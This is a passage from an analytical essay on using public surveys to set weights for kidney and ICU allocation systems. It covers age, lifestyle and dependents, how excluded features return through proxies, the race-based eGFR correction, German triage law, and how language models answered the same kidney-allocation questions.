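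The method also differs from deference in whose principles it uses. Savulescu and colleagues consider relying on principles that the public widely shares, but they prefer to emphasise theories that moral philosophers take seriously. They look for a balance, because a policy based on theories far from public opinion would lose legitimacy. The experts still have a good deal of freedom, because Savulescu and colleagues offer no formula for cases in which some theories support a popular judgment and others reject it. Savulescu accepts that it is unclear how to decide whether to revise the judgment or the theory.

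### Harris's objection

The philosopher John Harris denies that public preferences have any authority over such decisions. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine researchers. In his account, they find out what the public prefers, use it to persuade buyers and manufacturers that self-driving cars have the best solutions, treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that they may program the cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris argues that they fail at every step.

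Harris's objection applies to both policies. If a majority's choices can't license a car to kill one person rather than another, a majority's stated principles can't either. Harris might agree with a designer's decision to ignore status, but he would reject the designer's reason if it were only that most people say status shouldn't matter.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine researchers describe a more modest aim for surveys, which is to give policymakers more information about their constituents' views. They deny that what is popular is always right. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* takes no side on whether governments should move towards the public's preferences or try to change them. Either way, governments need to know what people find acceptable, because people may otherwise refuse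 to use a beneficial technology.

This answers Harris if researchers give their results to policymakers who are free to reject them. It does not defend a program that takes its weights directly from a survey, as Freedman and colleagues' simulated kidney exchange did, because then nobody decides whether the public was right.

Harris's own position also has problems. Savulescu describes him as an egalitarian who would give everyone who wants to live an equal chance, at least until they have had a reasonably long life. This implies tossing a coin between the two lifeboats, which almost everyone in Savulescu's survey refused to do. Savulescu and colleagues add that no ethical theory is generally accepted and that wording influences philosophers' intuitions too. Ignoring the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

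These replies give good reason to treat widely shared judgments as evidence about what is right, particularly if people still hold them after reflection. But they don't show that a majority can make it right to favour someone, so they don't answer Harris's objection to public authority.

### When each policy is stronger

Which policy has the better case depends largely on why people's choices and principles differ.

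| Why the answers differ | Stronger policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The survey had no option to treat people alike | Deferring | People had no way to choose what they believed in |
| People have a bias that they haven't noticed | Deferring | They would disown it if they saw it |
| People judged one case but stated a principle for all cases | Deferring | The system will apply a general rule |
| The principle is too vague to settle the case | Following | Choices can supply the missing weights |
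| People abandon the principle when they see its costs | Following | The choice is closer to their considered view |
| The feature was a proxy for something else | Neither yet | Researchers should state the other fact and ask again |

In the lifeboat case, someone may sincerely say that every person deserves an equal chance, then realise that this means tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. If they still want to save the five after thinking it over, they have found an exception to their principle, and a designer who held them to the original wording would misrepresent them. To tell such an exception from an unnoticed bias, researchers could show people the conflict and ask which answer they want to change.

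The decision is harder when people state a principle only to look fair. A designer can't justify deferring to the principle by saying that people endorse it, because they don't. Following their choices would better reflect what they want, but would act on a preference they are unwilling to defend in public. If that preference is for directors over cleaners, the better reason to ignore status is a moral argument that it shouldn't count, which does not depend on what the public sincerely believes.

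Designers will often have to act without knowing the cause, so they should consider which mistake would be worse. If a system wrongly defers to stated principles on status, the director gets an equal chance instead of the priority the public really wanted. If it wrongly follows choices, cleaners miss out on kidneys because of a bias the public rejects. The first mistake is much easier to defend to the person who loses, so deference is the safer default for status. It isn't safe for every feature, because a system that wrongly ignored how many people are at stake would let more people die.

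## The reasons for and against age, lifestyle and dependents

Few people openly defend counting social status, but many defend counting age, lifestyle and dependents. Their reasons can favour different patients, and a single weight for each feature combines those reasons. One way to separate them is to compare two patients who have the same chance of surviving and the same number of years to gain. Reasons based on medical differences then no longer apply.

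### Age

Someone who prefers younger patients may want to save as many years of life as possible. That means comparing patients' *expected life-years*, which is the chance that treatment works multiplied by the years the patient would then live. Younger patients usually have more expected life-years, but an older patient with a better prognosis can have more. Suppose treatment has a 50% chance of giving a 35-year-old another 20 years and an 80% chance of giving a 50-year-old the same. The younger patient has ten expected life-years and the older one has 16.

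The *fair innings* argument is based instead on how much life people have already had. The name comes from cricket, where an innings is a turn at batting. Savulescu credits the argument to Harris, who put a fair innings at about 70 years and thought that everyone below that age had an equal claim to life-saving treatment. The British economist Alan Williams gave extra weight to patients who would otherwise fall short of a normal lifespan. He thought dying in old age was a misfortune but not a tragedy, and *One and done?* reports that he included himself among those who should have lower priority.

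*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* points out that the argument depends on the age at which a patient would die without treatment. The argument therefore gives no priority to a young patient who would reach old age untreated.

Harris also used *equal worth* to argue against ranking patients by the years they have left. In his view, a life has value because the person living it wants it to continue, so a 60-year-old who wants to live has as strong a claim as a 20-year-old.

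The table shows how these arguments apply to three pairs of patients with equal chances of survival. It includes a stronger version of fair innings, which favours whoever has had less life so far.

| Argument | 35 and 50, each gaining 20 years | 20, gaining 60 years, and 60, gaining 20 | 40, gaining 5 years, and 70, gaining 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected life-years | Tie | The 20-year-old | The 70-year-old |
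| Fair innings with a cut-off at 70 | Tie | Tie | The 40-year-old |
| Less life so far | The 35-year-old | The 20-year-old | The 40-year-old |
| Equal worth, with no cut-off | Tie | Tie | Tie |

When the 35-year-old and the 50-year-old would each gain 20 years, the only argument for choosing the younger patient is that they have had less life so far. Savulescu describes this as a matter of what people deserve, because the younger person has had less of something good. Most of the people Wilkinson and colleagues surveyed chose the younger patient in such cases, so many of them may have reasoned this way.

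Other research suggests that the public cares about how much healthy life people get in total. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that people's answers to hypothetical cases fit fair innings better than *proportional shortfall*, which compares patients by the share of their remaining healthy life they stand to lose. By that measure, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who will both die without treatment are equally badly off, because each would lose all of their remaining healthy life.

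The argument for favouring people who have lived least would, taken literally, put a baby ahead of everyone else. Persad and colleagues reject this because a 20-year-old has a more developed personality and unfinished projects in which other people have also invested. Savulescu cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who compares life to an expedition up a mountain. Turning back just below the summit is worse than giving up when the climb was only a vague idea, or on the way home. This argument gives most weight to people in their thirties and forties, and it also applies when the medical facts are equal.

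Persad and colleagues argue that favouring the young differs from favouring one race or sex because everybody ages, so a rule that puts younger patients first can treat people equally over their whole lives. Somebody planning their own life would also want life-saving care while young, to have a better chance of reaching old age. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an American study in which older participants favoured younger patients only after imagining that they themselves might be either patient.

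Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, accepts for the sake of argument that fairness concerns whole lives, but denies that this justifies putting old patients last. Some 70-year-olds have had worse lives than some people half their age, often because of poverty, disability or discrimination. A rule that puts older patients last will therefore sometimes deny treatment to the person who has had the worse life. Davies finds priority for children easier to defend, because anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst off.

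Many surveys do not distinguish between putting the young first and putting the old last. Freedman and colleagues compared patients aged 30 and 70, so a preference for the younger one could support either policy. Wilkinson and colleagues mainly compared patients aged 55 and 82, 66 and 82, and 55 and 71. None of these patients was young, so the results support putting the old last, which is the policy Davies finds harder to justify. But when the choice was between a frail 66-year-old and a less frail 82-year-old, 44% of participants chose the older patient and 31% the younger.

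Official guidelines for the COVID-19 pandemic also disagreed about age. According to *Systemising triage*, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society would favour younger patients who had "lived through fewer life stages" when clinical priority was similar. Spain's health ministry rejected the idea as a violation of equal human dignity.

If both patients would gain the same number of years, a system that follows people's choices would still favour the younger one. The result of deferring to people's stated views is less certain. Most of the reasons people gave Chan and colleagues for counting age in ventilator decisions were medical, so a designer who deferred to them would treat these two patients as tied. But if most people endorsed fair innings when asked about it by name, the designer would favour the younger patient.

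Excluding age also produces a tie, but the result in other cases depends on what else the designer excludes. The British Medical Association's pandemic guidance ruled out decisions based on age while allowing doctors to consider the chance of survival. A system that excluded age but counted expected life-years would still favour younger patients most of the time, so Harris would object to it.

### Lifestyle

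Past drinking or smoking can matter for a *forward-looking* reason, because it helps predict whether a treatment will last, and for a *backward-looking* reason, because the patient may have caused the illness. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, describe a case in which only the forward-looking reason applies. Smoking did not cause a patient's osteoarthritis, a joint disease, but it makes recovery from a hip replacement harder. Only the backward-looking reason applies to a former heavy drinker whose new kidney would last as long as anyone else's.

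Only the backward-looking reason still applies to that former drinker. Its main philosophical support comes from *luck egalitarianism*, which Davies, De Marco and colleagues (2024) describe in *Responsibility and Healthcare* as the view that society should prevent or compensate for inequalities that do not result from people's own choices. Suppose one patient needs a heart partly because of how he lived, and another because of something she could not control. If he gets the only heart, she bears the consequences of his choices as well as her own bad luck.

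In *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments to see how far the public agrees. In the first, 188 people read about pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. One patient in each pair had abused drugs, drunk heavily, smoked or eaten badly, and the other got the kidney for that reason. Each participant saw every habit twice, once with a patient who stopped after diagnosis and once with a patient who carried on.

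Participants rated from 1 to 5 how responsible the patient was for the habit, for the kidney disease and for not getting the kidney. Stopping the habit lowered the rating for not getting the kidney by 0.79 points on average and changed the others much less. For heavy drinking, 75% held the patient responsible for not getting the kidney if the drinking continued, compared with 52% if it stopped. Stopping cannot undo the earlier drinking or the damage it did, but it comes before anyone decides who gets the kidney. The result may still mix both kinds of reason, because people could expect a patient who keeps drinking to damage the new kidney.

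In the second experiment, both patients had the same prospect of recovery and the same life expectancy. Every patient with an unhealthy habit had stopped, and a doctor thought relapse unlikely. In cases involving heavy drinking, drug abuse and smoking, 445 people decided whether to give the kidney to one of the patients or to choose at random. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with a different account of what the patients had known about the risk to their kidneys. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether it would be the patient's own fault if they lost the kidney because of the habit. The table averages the results over the three habits.

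| What the patients had known | Own fault (1 to 7) | Kidney to the patient without the habit | Choose at random | Kidney to the patient with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They knew the risk | 5.1 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| They did not know but could easily have found out | 4.8 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| They did not know and could not easily have found out | 4.6 | 62% | 37% | 1% |

Hosseini and colleagues report that, across all three groups, the patient without the habit got the kidney 67.6% of the time. They gave the same cases to language models, which mostly chose at random.

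People considered patients less at fault if they had not known about the risk, whether or not the information was easy to find. But when allocating the kidney, they treated patients who could easily have found out almost the same as patients who knew. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants expected such patients to have found out, much as courts can find people negligent for ignoring a risk they should have known about.

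In the bottom row, 62% of decisions still went against patients who could not easily have known the risk and would do as well as anyone after a transplant. Luck egalitarianism gives little support for these decisions, because people who cannot foresee a risk have not really chosen to run it. Some participants may not have believed that the patients' prospects were equal. Others may have disapproved of drinking, smoking and drugs, since all three groups held patients about equally responsible for the habit itself. A system that followed these choices could penalise patients for habits that people dislike.

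The same participants rated whether it would be unfair for a doctor to decide based on the habit. Their average rating was about 3.9, where 4 is neutral, so as a group they had no clear view. Yet when they had to allocate a kidney, they favoured the patient without the habit about two-thirds of the time. The lack of an equal-treatment option cannot explain this gap, because participants could choose at random.

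#### Addiction, knowledge and blame

Addiction weakens the claim that patients chose their illness. In the second experiment, people who thought habits were more controllable found it less unfair to count them, and nothing else reliably predicted how unfair people found it. Part of the moral disagreement may therefore come from disagreement about the facts of addiction, and opinions could change as people learn more. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed preferred to ask whether a patient had sought treatment.

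Health information also reaches some communities much better than others, as Hosseini and colleagues note. A system that ignores what patients knew will penalise some of them for risks nobody told them about. To avoid this, someone would have to establish what each patient knew, perhaps decades ago.

Doctors would probably be the ones asking patients about their lifestyle. Persad and colleagues warn that checking whether a patient has lived healthily can be slow, intrusive and demeaning. *The Ethics of Making Patients Responsible* says that doctors make patients responsible for tasks, such as changing a habit, but don't blame them if they fail. The paper defends this double standard, partly because it helps treatment, and argues that basing priority on responsibility would force doctors to assign blame. Patients would then have a strong reason to lie about their drinking, which would make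 their care worse and the policy unreliable. *Personal Responsibility Within Health Policy* (Friesen, 2016) calls holding patients responsible in this way unethical and ineffective.

Chan and colleagues reply that giving the kidney to someone else is not a punishment. Nobody proposes to withhold a kidney that no other patient needs, and a doctor can judge that patients are responsible without condemning them. They suggest a policy that presumes patients are responsible but lets them argue for an exception. Kidney patients on dialysis would usually have time to make their case, unlike someone who arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe.

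This answers the charge of punishment better than the charge of moral policing. Patients would still have to justify their past to people who control their treatment, and the most articulate patients would probably do it best.

Another defence, noted by Chan and colleagues, is that a widely known rule giving lower priority to patients with self-inflicted illness might persuade people to live more healthily. However, anyone who keeps smoking despite the risk of fatal disease seems unlikely to stop for fear of losing priority for a transplant. The rule also could not influence people who do not know their habit damages the kidneys.

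If the medical facts are equal, following people's choices would give the kidney to the patient without the habit. Deferring to their stated views would not clearly favour either patient, because people did not agree on a principle when asked directly about fairness. Excluding the habit would treat the patients as tied and leave the choice to a decision rule. A designer who excludes only blame for the habit can still count a medical estimate of how long the kidney will last.

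### Dependents

The main reason for counting dependents is that when a parent dies, the children lose someone who looks after them. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that the children would end up in foster care. Sparing children this loss is a *third-party benefit*, and it is just as large when both patients would get the same medical benefit from a transplant.

One participant in those interviews wanted to place "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". This reason for favouring parents treats childless people as worth less, but a person can favour parents without believing that. Persad and colleagues say that giving priority to essential health workers does not treat them as counting for more in themselves, because its purpose is to help others. Similarly, a parent could get the kidney for the children's sake, even though both patients'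 own claims are equal.

If effects on other people count, however, it is hard to see why only parents should benefit. A childless woman may care for a disabled neighbour who has nobody else. A single father has a stronger claim on these grounds than a father whose children have another capable parent. The number of dependents is therefore only a rough measure of how much others would lose.

Measuring that loss properly would mean asking how useful each patient is to other people, much as the Seattle committees did when they rationed dialysis. Most people in Chan and colleagues' ventilator survey said contributions to society should not count. A designer could limit dependents to children, because they cannot look after themselves, but would then have to explain why the neighbour's needs do not count.

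The case for giving health workers priority is stronger in an epidemic. A nurse who recovers can go back to treating patients with the same disease, so saving her may save some of them too. Persad and colleagues limit this kind of priority to people relevant to the shortage. Funeral directors, for example, might be essential to public health in an influenza pandemic but not when hospitals run out of intensive-care beds. A parent's recovery matters enormously to the children but seldom saves another patient. A nurse too ill to return to work before the epidemic ends has no claim to priority on these grounds either.

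The public does not seem to reason this way. In Wilkinson and colleagues' survey, 63% chose a hospital worker over someone with a non-essential job, but a larger share chose a parent of young children over someone without dependents. Chan and colleagues' ventilator survey suggests that gratitude matters as well as usefulness. About two-thirds of participants favoured health workers who had caught COVID-19 from their patients, but fewer than half favoured health workers who did not treat the disease.

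Official advice on who counts as essential has varied. The British Medical Association's examples of essential services included transport, electricity and water. Chan and colleagues say that, given public opinion, one could argue for adding the care of children and elderly people. They also report that Australia's health department listed people with dependents and front-line medical workers among those who should have priority when medical benefit does not settle the choice.

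Following people's choices and deferring to their principles would both favour the parent, but perhaps to different degrees. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would give little weight to features that raised concerns about fairness, or use them only to break ties. A system that deferred to that view would never let two children outweigh a better prognosis, while one that used weights estimated from choices might. A system that excluded dependents from consideration would give the parent and the childless patient the same chance, provided it chose by lottery.

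Suppose that the two kidney patients described at the start would each gain 20 years from a transplant. Patient A is 32 and had two drinks a day, and patient B is 55 and has two children. Deference probably favours B, because dependents are the only one of these features that people clearly say should count once the medical facts are equal. Excluding all three features leaves a tie. Following people's choices could favour either patient, depending on whether A's youth outweighs the drinking and B's children. To find out, researchers would need to survey people about patients who differ in all three features, and tell them that each patient would gain the same from the transplant.

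## Removing a feature from a system

One way to keep a feature out of a system is to never show it to the people whose choices set the weights, as Freedman and colleagues did with race. They accept that this does not keep out subtler bias.

Such bias could enter through the features that remain. Participants may have pictured the heavy drinker as someone from a group they look down on, and the weight on drinking would then partly reflect their view of that group. A weight can also affect one group more than another without any prejudice. Skin cancer is far more common among white Americans than among Black Americans, so a system that gives lower priority to patients who have had it will mostly affect white patients.

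### Dropping age from the kidney scores

Freedman and colleagues' participants accepted age as a criterion, but a designer might still exclude it to obey a law or because Harris's argument for equal worth seems right. In the model fitted to the participants' choices, being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, and having had skin cancer multiplies it by 0.291. If two patients both rarely drank, a 30-year-old who has had skin cancer scores 0.291 and a healthy 70-year-old scores 0.089. The model predicts that people would choose the younger patient in 0.291 ÷ (0.291 + 0.089), or about 77%, of comparisons.

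Now suppose the designer drops age and keeps the other weights. The 30-year-old still scores 0.291, but the 70-year-old scores 1 and wins 1 ÷ (1 + 0.291) of comparisons, also about 77%. The two percentages match by coincidence. A program that breaks ties by score would switch from always giving the kidney to the younger patient to always giving it to the older one.

The survey's eight patients form 28 pairs. Dropping age reverses the result in five of them, always in favour of the older patient, and produces a tie in another four. The other 19 keep the same winner.

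Excluding age is therefore a decision about who gets treated, and the 30-year-old who doesn't get a kidney because of it is owed a reason. That reason can't be public opinion, since most people would have chosen the younger patient. The second 77% describes a hypothetical public that cares about drinking and cancer but not about age.

### How a deleted feature comes back

The designer could instead delete age from the data and re-estimate the other weights. This would do little harm in Freedman and colleagues' survey, because the old and young patients had the same mix of drinking and cancer, so neither feature could act as a proxy for age. Records of real decisions are rarely this balanced, so the remaining features could act as proxies there.

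Suppose a hospital committee has scored 100 patients aged 50 and 100 aged 70. It took ten points off everyone aged 70 and ignored whether patients had retired. Ninety of the older patients are retired, compared with ten of the younger ones. A designer wants to copy the committee's judgement without its preference for the young, so they delete age from the data and fit a model to the scores. The retired patients lost nine points on average and the working ones lost one, so the model subtracts eight points for retirement.

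| Patients | Points the committee took off | Penalty after deleting age first | Penalty after estimating with age, then setting its weight to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 aged 70, retired | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 aged 70, working | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 aged 50, retired | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 90 aged 50, working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gap between the age groups | 10 | 6.4 | 0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the gap between old and young remains after the deletion. The ten people who retired by 50 are also worse off, because they now lose points for something the committee never penalized.

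The last column shows a better method, which is to leave age in the data while estimating the weights. The model can then compare retired and working people of the same age. Both groups lost the same number of points, so retirement gets no weight. The designer can then set the weight on age to zero, which removes the age penalty completely. This works only if someone has recorded the patients' ages. It also doesn't remove any penalty that the committee attached to retirement itself, which the designer would have to judge separately.

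Another response is to delete the proxies too. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers note in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* that many recent studies consider removing features such as a person's home zip code along with race and gender. But a hospital that deleted everything related to age would lose much of what doctors need to know, since frailty, other illnesses and the chance of surviving an operation all vary with age.

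There is a case for keeping a proxy for age, such as frailty, if it still predicts something that should count when patients of the same age are compared. If frail 70-year-olds die on ventilators more often than robust 70-year-olds, frailty helps predict survival beyond what age predicts. Retirement would probably fail this test. A system that counted frailty would still give older patients lower priority more often, because more of them are frail. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for excluding age. Someone who objects to treating old people's lives as less valuable can accept an estimate of who will survive, but Harris would want life expectancy excluded as well.

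This test also needs the patients' ages, and so does an audit. A hospital that had deleted them could not calculate the 6.4-point gap and might never learn that it existed. One solution is to store the sensitive feature in a separate file that auditors can open but the allocation program can't. Experiments on the finished system can also reveal proxies.

### Using a feature to correct for its influence

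Setting a weight to zero does not help when another input is distorted. Nyarko and colleagues give an example from American courts, where programs estimate how dangerous it would be to release a defendant before trial. They presented survey participants with the argument that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go. If so, three earlier arrests would be a weaker sign of danger in a Black defendant than in a white one. A program that ignores race would treat the two records alike and overestimate the Black defendant's risk.

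To reduce the effect of biased policing on its result, the program has to use the defendant's race when interpreting the arrest record. People who think a program should never take race into account will object to this, but those who mainly want to keep Black defendants from being disadvantaged will probably accept it.

Nyarko and colleagues suggest that policymakers choose between the two designs by building one model with the protected feature and one without it, and using the first only if it leaves the protected group better off. They add that it is unclear whether this procedure is legal in the United States. They also warn that abandoning blind programs could enable deliberate discrimination, and suggest keeping blindness as the default and requiring strong evidence for any exception.

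### Which inputs people think are fair

A designer could ask the public which inputs to remove. In 2017, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that helps judges decide whether to release defendants on bail (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2018). Participants rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the program's questionnaire.

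Among the 196 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history. Far fewer thought it fair to use education and behaviour at school (21%), the defendant's social life (23%) or the criminal records of family and friends (26%). A majority rated five of the ten inputs unfair. None of the ten was race or gender, so a designer who removed only the features protected by discrimination law would have kept all five.

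The researchers also asked about eight properties of each input, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private, under the person's control and a cause of the outcome. A simple statistical model used these ratings to predict whether a person would call an input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk group and 87% of the time for the other 380 participants, whom a survey firm had recruited to resemble the national population. People therefore seem to reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts, such as whether a bad neighbourhood leads people to break their bail conditions.

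Two of the eight properties concerned discrimination: whether using the input could harm a legally protected group, and whether belonging to such a group could cause the input. People agreed least on these two, and neither added significantly to the predictions. In a pilot survey, the most common reason for a judgement was relevance, which came up in 74% of responses. Asking people which inputs are fair is therefore a good way to find those they consider irrelevant, but a poor way to find proxies for race. Participants did reject neighbourhood safety, which could act as such a proxy, but possibly for other reasons.

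Removing inputs that people consider unfair can also make a system's predictions less accurate. In tests on two real datasets, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgic-Hlaca et al., 2018) found that using only inputs people considered fair made outcomes only slightly less fair, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable. In a transplant program, less accurate predictions could mean giving kidneys to people who benefit less from them.

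#### When people learn the cost

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people would still want a feature removed if removing it hurt the group it was supposed to protect. In July 2020 they surveyed a sample of 1,009 people that resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Some simply chose between a program that considered a defendant's race and one that did not. Of these, 90% preferred the race-blind program, 76% strongly. On the equivalent question about gender, 65% preferred the gender-blind program.

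Others first read the argument about arrests, or a similar one about women, who are less likely than men to commit violent crimes. The average preference in these groups was close to zero on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind program) to +3 (strongly prefer the other program). The researchers found shifts of similar size among 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

A third set of participants saw invented figures for how many defendants each program would release. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants who would go free. When the figures showed that using race would keep more Black defendants in jail, people gave almost the same answers as those who had received no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people who reject the use of race tend to assume it would hurt Black defendants.

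The main comparison is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. In the national sample, only 126 people received no information and 120 read an argument, and about half of each group answered about race and half about gender. The passages also presented only one side, so some readers may have deferred to the experts mentioned in them. Similar results among computer scientists and lawyers make a chance finding less likely, but they don't rule out deference, because those groups read the same passages.

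These results complicate the policy of deferring to the public's stated principles. "Race should not matter" may mean that nobody should look at a patient's race, or that nobody should be worse off because of it. Where the two conflict, designers should tell people what removing race would do before citing public opinion as the reason to remove it.

### Race in kidney function estimates

In American kidney medicine, taking race out of a calculation was only the first step. Doctors use a blood test to calculate the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), which estimates how quickly a patient's kidneys remove waste. A lower figure means a sicker patient. An adult on the national transplant list starts to build up waiting time when the figure falls to 20 millilitres a minute or below, or when regular dialysis begins. Waiting time strongly affects who is offered a kidney.

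For years, some formulas for estimating kidney function included a modifier for patients identified as Black. It raised their estimates by about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive, which made them look healthier than other patients with the same test result. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for OPTN's board, gives the example of a patient who would qualify with an estimate of 19 but doesn't because the modifier raises it to 22.

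On July 27, 2022, OPTN stopped accepting kidney function formulas that include race. Its committees had concluded that race is a social construct and an unsuitable proxy for genetic difference. The formula that the main kidney organisations now recommend still uses age and sex along with a blood test. People who want sex ignored when two patients compete for a kidney may not object to this, because the formula uses sex to measure how ill a patient is, not to decide whose life to save. A rule that excludes a feature therefore has to specify which step of the process it covers.

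The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a second policy, which took effect on January 5, 2023 and gave hospitals until January 3, 2024 to review their lists. If old records show, for example, that a Black patient's eGFR would have fallen to 20 on December 1, 2020 under a race-neutral formula, the patient's waiting time now starts on that date.

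Poff describes two disputes over the plan. The committees first proposed making the review voluntary because they feared that hospitals with long lists would object to the work, but public comments overwhelmingly favoured making it compulsory. Some committee members also wanted to exclude patients who had qualified through dialysis, arguing that doctors refer patients of every race too late, so it would be unfair to compensate only Black patients. Others replied that an inflated estimate could itself cause a late referral, and their view prevailed.

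Race is therefore no longer in the formula, but the waiting list still records it. Only patients registered as Black or African American can receive a correction, so an eligible patient whose race is recorded wrongly could lose years of waiting-time credit. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposes that hospitals keep a written procedure for confirming each new patient's race. The board approved the proposal in June 2025, effective September 10, according to OPTN's notice of the policy change. If OPTN had deleted race from its records, nobody could have found the patients the faulty formula had harmed.

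#### Effects on transplants

Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared patients who joined the list in the year before the ban with those who joined in the year after. Black patients' chance of receiving a dead donor's kidney within a year rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, while white patients' chance rose from 20.6% to 21.8%. But Asian patients' chance, to which the modifier had never applied, rose about as much as Black patients' did, from 18.0% to 21.3%. Something other than the ban must have helped at least some patients, and the second policy began halfway through the later period, so these figures can't show how much the ban itself did.

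A later study examined the corrections. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that more than 21,000 patients gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. HealthDay (2026) describes the study as quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers compared groups before and after the change without randomly assigning patients. Their result is stronger evidence than the simple rise in Li's figures, though hospitals differed in how consistently they made the corrections.

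Waiting time gives patients priority, so moving 21,000 people forward must have moved others back. Those others had done nothing wrong, but they had been ahead partly because a formula underestimated how ill the 21,000 were. Correcting that error is a stronger justification than the designer had in the age example, where the 30-year-old's advantage came from a preference, not a faulty measurement.

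### Rules that bar features outright

Some exclusions come from laws and professional codes. Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving rules out distinctions by personal features. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although it says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

A car has to recognise a child beside the road so that it can slow down, because the child may run out without warning. Car makers therefore can't comply with this code by removing age from the software. The software must detect age for safe driving, but give it no weight when choosing whom to hit.

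The British Medical Association's pandemic guidance leaves more room for proxies because it rules out age but not the chance of survival. According to Chan and colleagues, it also rules out disability, on the grounds that neither age nor disability determines how much a patient would benefit. A young patient with several illnesses may have a worse chance of survival than a healthy old one. The guidance excludes learning disabilities and other unrelated conditions but lets doctors consider frailty and other illnesses.

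A system that considers frailty can still be influenced by age and disability after both features are removed. Frailty is more common in old age, and if doctors judge it by how much help a person needs with everyday tasks, someone with a lifelong disability could count as frail despite having an ordinary chance of survival. A hospital that wanted to respect the ban on using disability would have to check that its measure of frailty also predicted survival among disabled patients.

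German lawmakers tried to close this gap. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that let doctors choose between patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival. It barred them from considering age, disability, degree of frailty or longer-term life expectancy. Considering longer-term life expectancy would have restored much of age's influence.

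Doctors challenged that law, and in a decision published in November 2025 the court declared its triage rules void. It held that the rules interfered with doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass them, since such rules are mainly a matter for the German states. The constitution still prohibits discrimination against disabled people, but the federal list of features that doctors had to ignore is gone. A hospital that had built the list into its software would now need another reason to keep each exclusion, such as a state law, a professional code or the moral case against counting that feature.

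## What language models do with these features

The designer of a scoring program can look up the weight on age and set it to zero, but a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no separate weight for age or dependents that anyone can look up. How it treats these features comes from the text it learned from and from later training in how to answer. Researchers study what a model does with a feature by giving it the same questions they give people and comparing the answers.

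### Age, drinking and dependents

In a study first posted in 2025, Dickerson and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. They reused 14 kidney choices from the survey by McElfresh and colleagues. In nine, the patients differed in only one feature: age, daily drinks or number of dependent children. The other five set these features against each other. They asked each model the 14 questions 60 times.

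When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly chose as most people did, giving the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices about dependents matched neither people's choices nor one another's. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, but only when nothing else differed. When the choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, and neither drank, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time.

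The answers on dependents also changed easily. Dickerson and colleagues shuffled the questions, described patient B first, and withheld the model's earlier answers. With two exceptions, these changes altered a model's choice only where the patients differed in dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer to five of the 14 questions when patient B was described first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. It makes little sense to say that a model gives dependents less weight than people do if the order of the descriptions can reverse its answer.

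The models' answers varied far less than people's. Across the 14 questions, 17.3% of people's answers went to the less popular patient. Llama 3.3 chose the patient it favored less in only 0.2% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 6.2%. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because asking one model 60 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling 60 people. But a hospital would probably consult one model over and over, as Dickerson and colleagues point out, so it would get the same side of a moral disagreement every time.

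Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models all 28 pairs of patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Every model agreed with people about which two patients should rank highest and which two lowest. In between, some models let a single feature settle everything:

- Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. They preferred a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had skin cancer to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank.
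- Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. They preferred a 70-year-old who rarely drank and had had skin cancer to a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily.

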